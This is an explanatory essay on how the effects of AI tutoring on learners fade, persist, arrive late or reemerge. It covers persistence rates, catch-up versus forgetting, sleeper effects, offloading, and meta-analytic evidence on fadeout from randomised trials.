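# Measuring delayed, fading and reemerging effects of AI tutoring on learners

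## What it means for a tutor's effect to fade, arrive late or return

An AI tutor is software built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that teaches through dialogue by explaining, asking questions or giving feedback. American schools began using such tutors in 2023, and Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, describe the experiments on them so far as small and short. Parents and schools care whether a learner knows more, still wants to learn and copes better alone years after the lessons stopped. Researchers who study preschools, reading programmes and teachers have followed learners for that long, and have seen effects shrink, disappear, come back and occasionally change sign.

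Four hypothetical AI tutors, A to D, each teach a large group of twelve-year-olds for one school year in a randomised trial, a study that assigns learners, classes or schools to conditions by chance. A control group carries on with ordinary lessons. When the programme ends, everyone takes a maths test, called the posttest. Each tutor has raised scores by 0.20 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

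Three years later the researchers test everyone again. Tutor A's pupils are still 0.20 SD ahead of their control group, while Tutor B's are only 0.05 SD ahead of theirs. Tutor C's pupils score the same as their control group, but more of them than of the control group go on to graduate from secondary school. Tutor D's pupils have fallen 0.10 SD behind their control group.

The posttest does not distinguish these tutors, and a larger sample would only measure the same 0.20 more precisely. Telling them apart requires a follow-up, which is a test or record taken some time after the programme has ended. For tutor C, even a follow-up at three years is misleading if it is the last one.

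### Calculating an effect and its persistence

Two formulas do most of the work:

effect at time t = (treated mean at t − control mean at t) / SD

persistence rate at t = effect at t / effect at posttest

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread, and dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare tests that use different scales. Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, prefer the control group's SD because a programme may change the spread of scores among the learners who receive it. Fadeout is the shrinking of the effect after the programme ends. In their example, a maths effect falls from 0.30 SD at posttest to 0.10 SD a year later, so the persistence rate is 33% of the posttest effect and fadeout is the other 67%.

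Suppose tutor B's control group averages 500 points at posttest, the treated group averages 520, and the SD is 100. The effect is 20/100, or 0.20. Three years later the control group averages 620 and the treated group 625, with the same SD. The effect is now 5/100, or 0.05, and the persistence rate is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

| Tutor | Effect at posttest | Effect after three years | Persistence rate | Pattern |
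|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100% | Full persistence |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 25% | Partial fadeout |
| C | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0% | Complete fadeout, then higher graduation |
| D | 0.20 | −0.10 | −50% | Delayed harm |

Delayed harm is a loss that is absent or small at first and grows with time. Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects*, cite an example from a preschool programme whose effect on achievement tests was positive at the end of preschool but negative by second grade.

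The persistence rate can mislead if the two tests measure different skills, because a failure to carry over to other skills will look like fadeout. Bailey and colleagues describe a kindergarten programme that improved scores on tests of number sense but, a year later, showed no effect on a broad maths test that the children had not taken before. The gain in number sense may have lasted, but we can't tell from the broad test.

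The SD can also change. If older pupils' scores spread out and the SD rises from 100 to 125, a constant lead of 20 points falls from 0.20 to 0.16 SD, and the persistence rate is 80%. Bailey and colleagues judge such shifts too small to explain the fadeout that trials usually find. The persistence rate also becomes erratic when the posttest effect is close to zero, and it is undefined when that effect is exactly zero.

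### Forgetting and catch-up

In the worked example, the effect could have faded without any pupil forgetting anything. Tutor B's pupils gained 105 points over the three years, and the control group gained 120. This is called catch-up, because the control group closes the gap by learning the same skill later.

Now suppose tutor B had taught something that schools never cover, such as Morse code. The control group stays at 500 while the treated group falls from 520 to 505. The effect is again 0.05 and the persistence rate 25%, but this time the cause is forgetting. Refresher lessons might restore the pupils' Morse code, but they would do much less in the maths example, where the effect faded because classmates had learned the same material.

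To tell whether an effect fades because treated children forget or because the control group catches up, researchers need each group's scores over time on one continuous scale, as well as the difference between them. They had such scores from a trial that randomly assigned schools in Buffalo and Boston to use Building Blocks, a preschool maths curriculum. Its effect was 0.63 SD at the end of preschool and had shrunk to about 40% of that by the end of first grade. Both groups' scores rose throughout, but the control group's rose faster. Results from programmes that aim to raise IQ are harder to interpret. Treated children's scores fall after the programme ends, which looks like forgetting. But an IQ score ranks a child against others of the same age, so it can fall even while the child learns more every year.

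Some early-childhood researchers prefer to call fadeout "catch-up" and see it as good news. In Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?*, Bailey, Watts and Hart reject this view. In a randomised trial, the control group shows how the treated pupils would have done without the programme, so if the control group has caught up, the treated pupils are doing no better than they would have anyway. That seems right for the tested skill, but the programme may still have helped in other ways. The three researchers suggest, for example, that an early reading programme might leave pupils with a liking for books.

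A test score can also miss what remains after forgetting. People who once mastered a list of words need fewer attempts to master it again than they did the first time, even when they can no longer recite it. Memory researchers call this "savings". Two groups with identical follow-up scores could therefore differ in how fast they relearn, and only a test of relearning would show the difference.

### Sleeper effects

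A sleeper effect is an effect absent at posttest that appears later. By that definition none of the four tutors has one, since all of them showed 0.20 SD at posttest. Tutor C's pattern is reemergence: an effect seen at posttest fades and a later effect follows, often on a different outcome. (Bailey and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They keep "reemergence" for a return in the same domain and call a later effect in another domain "emergence".)

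The psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues coined the term "sleeper effect" in 1949, following their research on propaganda. During the Second World War they had studied the *Why We Fight* films, which the US Army showed to its soldiers, and asked for the men's opinions either five days or nine weeks after a screening. According to Kumkale's encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, the film appeared to have had no impact at five days, but at nine weeks the men who had seen it had moved towards its position, while the others had not.

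Their favoured explanation, as Hovland and Weiss (1951) describe it, was that an audience may distrust the communicator's motives and discount the message at first. With time, people would remember the message but forget its source. Hovland and Weiss proposed instead that the mental link between message and source weakens, because most participants in their own experiment could still name the source weeks later.

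The effect then proved hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven replications with 656 people, retested them after 10 to 14 days and found essentially no change in their opinions. They also pointed out that the original result relied on only some of the opinion questions, which had not been chosen by a rule set in advance. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, produced the effect reliably, but under fairly special conditions. People had to note the important arguments, learn only afterwards that the source was doubtful, and rate its trustworthiness straight away. On their account, the message and the doubt about its source initially have about equal and opposite effects on opinion, but the effect of the doubt fades sooner.

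Research on the sleeper effect uses strict definitions that are also useful for studying tutors. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), separates absolute from relative sleeper effects. In an absolute effect, the group that received the doubted message moves towards it over time and an untreated group does not. In a relative effect, the group that received the doubted message may merely lose less ground than a group that heard the message from a trusted source. Suppose a trial compares an AI tutor with a human tutor and has no untutored group. If the human tutor's pupils lose their early lead, the AI tutor's pupils will seem to improve late even if they haven't improved at all. Kumkale and Albarracín also exclude cases where a message first backfires and the backlash then dies down. Similarly, if a tutor's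 pupils are 0.10 SD behind a comparison group at posttest and level with it a year later, it would be a mistake to report a delayed benefit, because an initial harm has only worn off.

Education researchers use the term more loosely. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, note that it has come to cover almost any effect that appears unexpectedly late. In education it often means tutor C's pattern. The famous case is the Perry Preschool Project of the 1960s, whose effect on IQ faded to almost nothing but whose pupils later earned more and committed less crime. Sharing a term with the persuasion research can suggest that the mechanism is also the same. In the persuasion experiments, distrust of the source suppressed the effect at first and later stopped doing so, but nobody has identified a counterpart in schooling.

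### Tutors, older software and chatbots

Tutoring software is decades older than large language models. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the earlier systems as interactive problem sets that adapt to the pupil and give feedback and hints. Programmers wrote those hints in advance. The software could mark an answer wrong and display a hint, but it could not discuss the pupil's reasoning. A few systems, such as AutoTutor, could hold conversations within a limited range, but they were expensive to develop. An AI tutor instead composes a reply to whatever the pupil types.

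A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can do that too. An AI tutor differs mostly in its instructions, and sometimes in extra training or links to a curriculum. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. It used general models with only two prompts, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for live tutoring. Because the two kinds of product differ so little, whether a study calls its software a tutor or a chatbot matters less than whether the software was set up to give students the answers.

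Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school maths students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. One group practised with a general GPT-4 chatbot, another with a version that gave hints, and a control group without AI. During practice, the chatbot group's grades were 48% higher than the control group's, and the hint group's were 127% higher. In a later exam without the software, the chatbot group did 17% worse than the control group, while the hint group scored about the same as the control group, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

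### With the tool, without it, and on new material

The practice grades in that experiment measure performance with the tool, which depends on both the student and the software. The exam grades measure what the students could do by themselves, because the exam was an unassisted test, one taken without access to AI. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, argue that research on AI in education regularly confuses the two. Their main example is a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure learning and found an effect of 0.7 SD on "academic performance". They think the figure probably reflects success on the immediate task. The size of the effect is itself a reason for doubt, since human tutoring programmes average roughly 0.3 SD.

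An unassisted test still doesn't measure how well a student can learn new material alone. A student may pass an exam on the chapter she practised and be no better, or worse, at working through the next chapter from a textbook. To measure that, a researcher would have to give both groups an unfamiliar topic and time to study it without AI before testing them. Such a test is meant to address the concern about offloading, which is letting a tool do the mental work that would have produced learning. Yan and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on essay writing in which students left it to the AI to check drafts against the marking criteria. Someone who never practises judging her own work may find it harder to study unaided later on. That is an inference from how students behaved while they had the tool, and Yan and colleagues list the long-term effects among the things researchers have yet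 to examine.

### How long the tutor ran and how long ago it stopped

Treatment duration is how long learners had access to the tutor, and the follow-up horizon is the time from their last use of it to the last measurement. They are easy to confuse because a long trial sounds like long-term evidence.

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutor in public schools. Over two school years, randomly chosen grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khan Academy's practice exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial maths sessions. Assignment to the programme raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year. Pupils took the benchmark tests each term, while the programme was still running. Some had already left the sessions because their maths had improved, so the average mixes current users with recent ones. For most purposes,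 though, the estimates have a treatment duration of up to two years and a follow-up horizon of about zero. They measure the programme's effect while a school keeps using it, and any of the four imaginary tutors could have produced them.

The effects of a short treatment can be measured days or weeks later. In a companion experiment with a single class in the same district, the researchers tested pupils one week after they had used an AI tutor and found small, imprecise gains. Hovland's soldiers watched one film and answered questions up to nine weeks later. A test taken without AI may still capture only short-run effects. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked on a task with or without an AI assistant and then answered further questions without it. Some of the gain carried over, which the paper describes as "short-run unassisted performance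 after AI exposure, not durable skill formation". Watts and colleagues' review of fadeout included only trials that measured learners at least six months after the programme ended.

Long follow-ups have a particular drawback with AI tutors, because the product changes while researchers wait. In January 2026, midway through the Tennessee trial's second year, Khan Academy switched Khanmigo from a chat window that pupils had to click on to one that opened by default. A three-year follow-up of those pupils would probably measure the effects of a version that schools could no longer get.

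## Why effects on learners shrink, last or return: the theories

All four hypothetical tutors raised scores by 0.20 SD, but their effects then diverged. Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms that could produce each path. They developed most of these theories by studying preschool programmes, which have some of the longest follow-ups, so applying them to AI tutoring takes some guesswork about how closely older learners using a chatbot resemble preschoolers.

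### Skills that build on other skills

The economists Flávio Cunha and James Heckman gave the most optimistic account in 2007, that "skill begets skill". *Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2017) describes two processes behind it. Through self-productivity, children build complicated skills from simpler ones, as when they use counting to add and adding to multiply. Through dynamic complementarity, children who already know more gain more from the same later teaching.

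Suppose two children take the same addition lessons, but only one can already count well. The gap between them widens if the better counter learns more from the lessons, and narrows if the weaker counter learns more because the lessons spend time on what the other child already knows. In the second case, economists call the early and later teaching substitutes.

A single line of arithmetic covers both cases:

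gap next year = a × gap this year

If a lead is multiplied by a each year, it lasts or grows when a is 1 or more, as it did for tutor A. When a is 0.4, a lead of 0.20 SD falls to 0.08 SD after one year, 0.03 after two and 0.01 after three.

Much of the support for a high value of *a* comes from correlations. Children who are good at maths when they start school tend to be good at it years later, even after researchers adjust for many other differences. If those correlations were causal, about 40% of an early maths gain should survive for five years. But in a 2020 review, Bailey and colleagues put the loss after early maths programmes at about 60% a year, which would leave only 1% after five years if it continued. A causal reading also implies that teaching maths early would help later reading about as much as teaching reading early, which is hard to believe. More likely, stable things about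 a child, such as general ability or a supportive home, raise scores in every subject at every age, and a programme that raises one score doesn't change them.

Results from the Building Blocks preschool trial fit that interpretation. Researchers compared children who had received the curriculum with control children who had the same maths scores at the end of preschool. Over the next year the control children learned more, and the difference was almost as large as the whole fadeout. They had reached the same scores without the programme, presumably helped by advantages that kept helping them after preschool ended.

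### Why the control group catches up

Cunha and Heckman's kind of model can also produce fadeout. Bailey and colleagues imagine a skill that children can learn equally well in either of two years. Control children get two units of teaching each year, while treated children get three in the first year and one in the second. The treated group is ahead after the first year, but both groups know the same amount by the end because the programme moved one unit of teaching forward without changing the total of four.

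Young children also learn so fast that others soon catch up with a child who is ahead. On American national tests, children gain more than one SD in kindergarten, so a lead of 0.20 SD equals at most ten weeks of learning. In middle school, pupils gain less than a third of an SD a year, so the same lead equals seven months or more. However, pooled trials show fairly similar fading in early childhood and adolescence, according to Education Next. If catch-up were the whole explanation, effects on twelve-year-olds should fade much more slowly than effects on five-year-olds.

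Adults may make the effects of tutoring fade faster. A teacher who sees that the tutored pupils are ahead may spend more time with the others, and parents may stop helping with homework. In *On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out*, Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) name such side effects as one of the two most likely reasons why treated pupils learn more slowly afterwards. The other is that pupils cannot build on what they learned. There is little direct evidence on how adults respond, and it is mixed. Currie and Thomas found that black children who had attended Head Start, the US government's preschool programme for poor families, went on to worse schools than other black children. Gelber and Isen found that parents of Head Start children later invested slightly more in them at home, by 3% to 8% of a standard deviation. This second result is more reliable because the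 data came from a randomised trial.

Forgetting and catch-up can both shrink effects. In a simple model by Campbell and Frey, children who know more forget more and children who know less learn faster, so the two groups converge even though both keep improving. Kang and colleagues analysed the Building Blocks tests question by question and estimated that extra forgetting in the treated group was about a quarter the size of the first year's fadeout. But Dietrichson and colleagues found evidence against forgetting in school programmes for struggling pupils. The studies differ in ages and methods, so both results may be right, but neither points to forgetting as the main cause.

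### Three conditions for a lasting skill

If most fadeout happens because the control group catches up, a programme should teach skills that the control group will not learn anyway. Bailey and colleagues include this among three conditions for what they call a "trifecta" skill. The skill must be malleable, meaning that a programme can change it, and fundamental, meaning that later skills or life outcomes depend on it. Most children must also be unlikely to acquire it without the programme.

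Many obvious candidate skills are unsuitable. General intelligence is fundamental but hard to change. Teaching a preschooler to identify a picture as a "blue house" may raise the child's score on an intelligence test, but the knowledge has little other use. Counting and letter recognition are both teachable and fundamental, but nearly every child learns them soon after starting school. Schools already look for skills that are useful and easy to teach, so few are left for a special programme. The researchers' tentative list includes fractions, algebra, advanced literacy, vocational skills and academic motivation.

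The third condition depends on the control group as much as on the skill. An AI tutor that teaches pupils next term's fractions a little early does roughly what Building Blocks did. The same lessons could have a lasting effect in a school where many pupils would otherwise never master fractions.

The theory implies that effects on open-ended skills, such as vocabulary, should last longer than effects on skills that nearly everyone eventually masters. *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts* reports some evidence against this. Effects on both kinds of skill faded, with some sign that effects on open-ended skills faded more.

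### Better schooling afterwards

Another theory, called "sustaining environments", is that an early gain lasts only if later teaching is good enough to build on it. A child who can already add when kindergarten starts will gain nothing from that if the class spends the year on counting. If the theory is right, gains should fade more slowly in good schools than in bad ones.

The best supporting evidence comes from Rucker Johnson and Kirabo Jackson's study of court-ordered increases in American school spending, which found that Head Start did more for adult education and earnings when children went on to schools whose budgets had risen. But Pedro Carneiro and colleagues, who randomly assigned pupils to classrooms throughout elementary school, found that the benefit of having an effective teacher faded just as much when the next teacher was also effective. In Denmark, a nurse-visiting programme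 and a preschool programme each raised children's eventual education, but children who received both did no better than those who received only one.

Bailey, Watts and Hart suggest in Education Next that a treated group's lead may shrink because a good kindergarten teacher probably spends more effort on the children who are behind, which helps the control group more. The lead might then last longest in a low-quality school, where nobody catches up, so a high persistence rate doesn't always mean that a school is good. A pooled study of one preschool maths curriculum, *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, supports this explanation. It found that effects faded faster at sites where pupils learned more in the following year.

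### Doors, batons and networks

The mechanisms so far concern the taught skill itself, and none of them easily explains why tutor C's pupils graduated more often even though they had lost their test-score lead. The programme must have changed something besides that skill before the lead disappeared.

A temporary gain in skill may give a student a lasting opportunity. A student who crams for a college entrance exam soon forgets the test-taking tricks, but may by then have a place at a better college. Bailey and colleagues compare this to catching a train. Sprinting helps only while the train is in the station, and once aboard the passenger can stop running. The theory predicts a lasting effect on a later outcome, even if the original skill fades completely, provided that the gain came at the right moment. A 0.20 SD gain from a tutor could matter a great deal in the month before a placement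 exam and very little a year earlier.

In Chicago's public schools, for example, pupils whose eighth-grade maths scores fell below a cutoff had to take a double dose of algebra in ninth grade. Cortes and Goodman compared pupils just below the cutoff with pupils just above it. The extra algebra made pupils 12 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school within five years and 11 points more likely to enrol in college. It also raised their verbal scores on a college entrance exam by more than their maths scores. Algebra knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the larger verbal gain, so passing a crucial course on time may have kept these pupils engaged with school.

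Tutoring can have lasting effects by helping pupils get into opportunities such as honours classes, but these effects are limited in two ways. First, the effects of each step multiply. If tutoring makes a pupil 20 percentage points more likely to enter an honours class, and the class makes college 20 points more likely, tutoring raises the chance of college by only 4 points. Second, where places are limited, one pupil's entry keeps another out. If the excluded pupil is in the trial's control group, the measured benefit will be larger than a district could get by tutoring everyone.

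Martin Woodhead's relay race analogy, from 1988, is a more general version of this idea. Hart and colleagues explain that a burst of progress in one skill may improve a second set of skills before it fades. For example, an early reading gain might make a child more confident in class, and that confidence might later help with science. Each effect is temporary, but the next begins before it ends. A researcher who retested only reading would record complete fadeout.

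According to Bailey and colleagues' more recent Large Interconnected Network Theory, a gain spreads through many small effects among skills, relationships and surroundings, rather than along a single chain. Some of these effects feed back into the skill where the gain began.

In an invented example, a programme raises one of ten skills by 0.50 SD and leaves the other nine unchanged. Each year, every skill keeps half of its own lead and gains 5% of the lead in each of the other nine. After five years, the taught skill's lead has shrunk to 0.05 SD, while each of the other nine has gained about 0.04 SD. On a test of the taught skill alone, 90% of the effect would be gone, but the average lead across all ten skills would have fallen only from 0.05 to 0.04 SD.

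The network theory predicts that effects will drop quickly and then level off at a long, low plateau, so effects in adulthood should be about as large as those left after the drop. It does not predict the large rebound associated with sleeper effects. Hart and colleagues found roughly this plateau when they pooled trials with adult follow-ups. The theory also implies that forecasting which skills will produce the most lasting benefits may be very hard. If so, the range of skills a tutor initially affects would matter, as well as the size of its effect on the taught topic.

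### Methods that look best too early

Memory researchers study a simpler situation in which any loss is forgetting, as with the Morse code lessons. Even there, which method gives better results can depend on when learners are tested.

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) asked 120 undergraduates to study short prose passages. The students read one passage twice. They read another once and then wrote down everything they could remember of it, with no feedback. Each student took a final recall test after five minutes, two days or one week.

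| Final test | Recalled after rereading | Recalled after self-testing |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| After 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| After 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Students who reread a passage recalled more of it after five minutes than students who tested themselves, but 14 percentage points less after a week. A second experiment, with 180 students, found a larger reversal. Students who studied a passage in four sessions recalled 83% of it after five minutes and 40% after a week. Those who studied it once and then tested themselves three times recalled 71% after five minutes and 61% after a week. Before the final test, the students who had only reread were the most confident that they would remember the passage.

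An evaluator with only the five-minute results would have recommended the worse method, and so would the students. The usual explanation is that recalling something strengthens the memory more than seeing it again, although the effort lowers scores at first. Similarly, students whose AI tutor gives clear explanations on request may score higher at the end of the session than students whose tutor keeps asking questions, but lower a week later. The ranking in the experiment reversed within a week, but the experiment doesn't show what happens over years.

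### Offloading and delayed harm

Self-testing works because students have to recall the material themselves, and offloading removes that work. A student stuck on an algebra problem can try a method, notice that it fails and look for another, or can ask a chatbot for the next step. The chatbot is quicker and usually right, but a student who asks it practises neither the algebra nor how to find a way forward when stuck.

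A student who hasn't learned the algebra should do poorly on an unassisted test soon afterward, as the chatbot group did in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, so teachers have a chance to notice this early harm. Harm can be delayed when the student learns the current topic well enough, perhaps because the software explains it well, but gets little practice at planning, checking work and recovering from mistakes. The student then does fine on a posttest of the current topic but may struggle with later topics that depend on those habits. A student who finds unaided work harder also has more reason to ask for help again, which could widen the gap while the tool remains available.

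Each link in this chain is plausible, but those exam results are relevant only to the first. There are also reasons to expect less harm. A student who lets the software do the arithmetic may spend the time saved on harder reasoning. Catch-up also applies to losses as well as gains, so if schools later teach everyone to check their work, the students who fell behind may recover. A lasting loss requires something like the three conditions for a lasting gain: the tool must be able to weaken the skill, later learning must depend on that skill, and ordinary schooling must fail to rebuild it. Independent study may well meet these conditions, since schools seldom teach it as a subject.

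### An invented model with two skills

A small model shows how a good posttest can precede a loss. Its numbers are invented and describe no real tutor. Let x be the gap between treated and control pupils in the knowledge that the tutor taught, and let y be the gap in independent study skill, both in SD. After the programme ends, the gaps change each year as follows:

next year's x = 0.4x + 0.5y

next year's y = 0.9y

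Pupils keep 40% of their lead in knowledge each year, close to the rate for early maths programmes. They also gain or lose knowledge depending on how well they study alone, a skill that changes slowly.

Every tutor in the table below produces a knowledge lead of 0.30 SD at posttest. They differ only in y, which the posttest does not measure.

| Study-skill gap (y) at posttest | x at posttest | x after 1 year | x after 2 years | x after 3 years |
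|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| +0.10 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

In the first row, x after one year is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−0.10), or 0.07. By then y is −0.09, so x after two years is 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.5 × (−0.09), or −0.02.

After one year, the first and last rows both look like ordinary fadeout, with persistence rates of 23% and 57%. After three years, pupils are behind the control group if the tutor weakened their study skill and ahead if it strengthened it. By then, the original 0.30 SD knowledge gain contributes only 0.02 to x. The study-skill gap, which nobody measured, began at a third the size of the knowledge gain but now contributes 0.07 in one direction or the other, enough to determine the long-run result.

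That conclusion depends heavily on the 0.9. If study skill faded as fast as knowledge, with 0.4 in place of 0.9, the first row would be 0.07, 0.01 and almost exactly zero, and the delayed harm would nearly disappear. Pooled trials give some reason to doubt the 0.9. Hart and colleagues report that effects on social and emotional skills lose about half their size within a year, much like effects on academic skills. Nobody has measured how quickly effects on independent study fade after AI tutoring.

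### Telling the theories apart

Several of these mechanisms produce the same falling curve on a test of the taught skill. Separating them takes other measurements.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills building on skills | Treated pupils learn the next topic faster | Control pupils with equal scores learn it faster |
| Catch-up | Both groups improve, the control group faster | The gap closes on material that the control group never studies |
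| Forgetting | Treated pupils now miss questions they once got right, and relearn them quickly | Treated pupils still answer the same questions correctly |
| Sustaining environments | Effects last longer among pupils randomly assigned to better later teaching | Better later teaching makes no difference, or speeds up fadeout |
| Open doors | Long-run effects appear only where the gain changed a placement or a promotion | Equal long-run effects where no placement was at stake |
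| Relay race | A second skill improves before the first fades | No other skill moves in between |
| Network | Small effects on many untaught skills, and similar ones in adulthood | One skill accounts for nearly all of the later effect |
| Offloading | Treated pupils do worse when they study a new topic unaided | They study a new topic as well as the control group |

Bailey and colleagues warn that skill building and open doors are especially hard to separate because no study is likely to measure every relevant skill and every relevant change in a pupil's surroundings. Comparing sites can help, as in Sarah Cohodes's study of a programme that put children in late elementary school on an accelerated curriculum. The programme's effects on how far pupils eventually went in education were larger at sites where it had kept them on track, for instance by making them less likely to repeat a grade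 and more likely to take the SAT, but not at sites where it had raised test scores. This pattern favours the open-doors explanation over skill building.

Testing the theory of sustaining environments requires randomising pupils twice. Researchers would first assign pupils to the tutor or to ordinary lessons, then a year later assign half of each group to enriched teaching. The theory holds if the enrichment helps the tutored pupils more than the others. Giving extra teaching only to the treated group, as in a follow-up to Building Blocks, can't test the theory, because the extra teaching might have helped the control group just as much.

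Researchers can look for offloading without waiting years if they test how well learners study a new topic unaided on the day of the posttest. In the invented model, that would mean measuring y while x is still 0.30.

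## How fast effects fade in randomised trials followed for up to two years

Most theories of fadeout came from preschool research, but effects have also faded in other interventions, including school curriculum reforms, charter schools and drug-prevention programmes for teenagers (Bailey, Watts and Hart, 2026). To measure how fast effects fade, researchers need trials that tested the same children when a programme ended and again later, and there are fewer of these than one might expect.

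A research group that includes all three of them built the dataset behind most of the figures below. They started with 305 studies from eight earlier meta-analyses, on subjects from phonics to substance use, and kept the randomised trials that had measured a cognitive or social-emotional skill in the same children at least six months after posttest. Eighty-five studies qualified. The group dropped another 89 trials because nobody had followed the children that long.

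*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 programmes from this dataset, with 56,662 participants and 450 outcomes. A 2025 analysis by Watts and colleagues covers 87 programmes and 461 outcomes. The two analyses overlap almost completely, so their agreement doesn't count as replication. Both include only outcomes measured with the same test at posttest and follow-up, so a switch to a broader test can't be mistaken for fadeout.

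### The average effect after one and two years

The programmes began between 1962 and 2013 and lasted about seven months on average. Children were just under eight on average at the start, and the oldest were 14. About half of the programmes taught language or literacy, about half worked on social and emotional skills, and 8% taught maths. The table uses the averages from Watts and colleagues and compares each set of outcomes with its own posttest.

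| Time since posttest | Outcomes | Effect at posttest (SD) | Effect at follow-up (SD) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | 431 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 68% |
| 1 to 2 years | 90 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 28% |
| 2 to 3 years | 33 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 31% |
| 3 to 4 years | 30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 29% |
| More than 4 years | 13 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 29% |

The posttest effects differ from row to row because researchers tend to keep following programmes that started well. The average posttest effect was 0.30 SD across all 461 outcomes, but 0.49 SD for the 13 outcomes with the longest follow-ups. The final effect of 0.14 SD for those 13 outcomes was therefore 29% of their posttest effect. Comparing it with the overall average of 0.30 SD would wrongly suggest that 47% remained.

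The first row, for 6 to 12 months, is fairly solid. Watts and colleagues recalculated the averages in several ways, and the share of the effect left stayed between 58% and 74%. The second row, for one to two years, is much less certain. If trials are weighted by their number of participants, the effect falls only from 0.26 SD to 0.16 SD, which leaves 62% instead of 28%. Effects probably keep shrinking in the second year, but nobody knows by how much.

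### Why researchers quote 46%

The figure that researchers usually quote for the first year is lower than 68%. Watts and colleagues put persistence at 46%. *Timing Matters*, an article on reading progress, cites 45% from Hart and colleagues' analysis, and 18% for one to two years. These are "conditional persistence rates", which answer a slightly different question from the persistence rate defined earlier. Watts and colleagues plotted every follow-up effect against its posttest effect and fitted a line:

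effect after 6 to 12 months = 0.06 + 0.46 × effect at posttest

The 46% is the slope of that line. If one programme's effect is 0.10 SD larger than another's at posttest, the line predicts that it will be 0.046 SD larger at follow-up. The line also has a constant of 0.06 SD, which is added to every programme's predicted follow-up effect. The predicted share of the effect that remains therefore depends on the size of the posttest effect.

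| Effect at posttest (SD) | Predicted effect after 6 to 12 months (SD) | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 106% |
| 0.15 | 0.13 | 86% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 66% |
| 0.60 | 0.34 | 56% |

Small effects seem to last and large ones seem to fade, even though all four rows come from the same line. This pattern has misled people about which programmes work. Programmes for children over seven produced effects of 0.21 SD at posttest and 0.19 SD at follow-up, which looks like near-complete persistence. Watts and colleagues warn against that reading, because if a programme for older children had a larger posttest effect, more of that effect would probably fade.

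The constant of 0.06 is hard to interpret. Watts and colleagues suggest that programmes also help in ways the posttest misses, for example by changing how a child gets on with teachers. They add that some of the constant may be error specific to individual studies, which would be less likely to recur at scale. Random error in the posttest estimates could also contribute, because it tends to flatten a fitted line and raise its constant. The true slope could then be somewhat above 0.46 and the true constant below 0.06. Errors that persist to follow-up would instead raise the fitted slope, for example if the treated children happened to be stronger from the start.

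### Which programmes last

Education researchers have suggested many ways to make an effect last, such as starting early, running the programme for longer, involving parents and adding teaching time. Watts and colleagues compared the slope for programmes with and without each of twelve such features. Seven of the comparisons are below.

| Feature | Slope with it | Slope without it |
|---|---|---|
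| Children aged seven or under | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Targets both cognitive and social-emotional skills | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Lasts seven months or more | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Involves parents | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Adds teaching time | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Selects children by ability | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Targets language or literacy | 0.42 | 0.45 |

None of the twelve features identified a group of programmes with full persistence. Only the first two differences in the table were even borderline significant, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.05. With twelve comparisons, one or two such results can easily occur by chance, and a conservative correction would require a p-value below about 0.004. The age difference was also not consistent over time. At one to two years the slope was 0.32 for programmes that started early and −0.03 for the others, though these estimates are based on only 84 outcomes.

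Longer programmes kept no more of their posttest effect than shorter ones, which matters for any plan to run a tutor for several years. The comparison split programmes at seven months, and the longest lasted three years, so a much longer treatment might still behave differently. But nothing here suggests that a long treatment makes up for a short follow-up.

Persistence varied a great deal between studies. The slope had a standard deviation of 0.24, so about a third of studies would have a slope below 0.22 or above 0.70. When Watts and colleagues added all of the features to the model at once, the standard deviation fell only to 0.18, and adding further details about the outcomes did no better. Of the 199 effects that were above 0.20 SD at posttest, 37 (19%) had not shrunk a year later. Watts and colleagues could see no pattern among those 37.

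Perhaps the features were too crude. A yes-or-no code for "involves parents" puts a monthly newsletter in the same category as weekly home visits. Persistence may instead depend on local circumstances that won't recur, such as what one district happened to teach the following year. In either case, a description of a programme helps very little in predicting its later effects once we know its posttest effect.

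### Social and emotional skills

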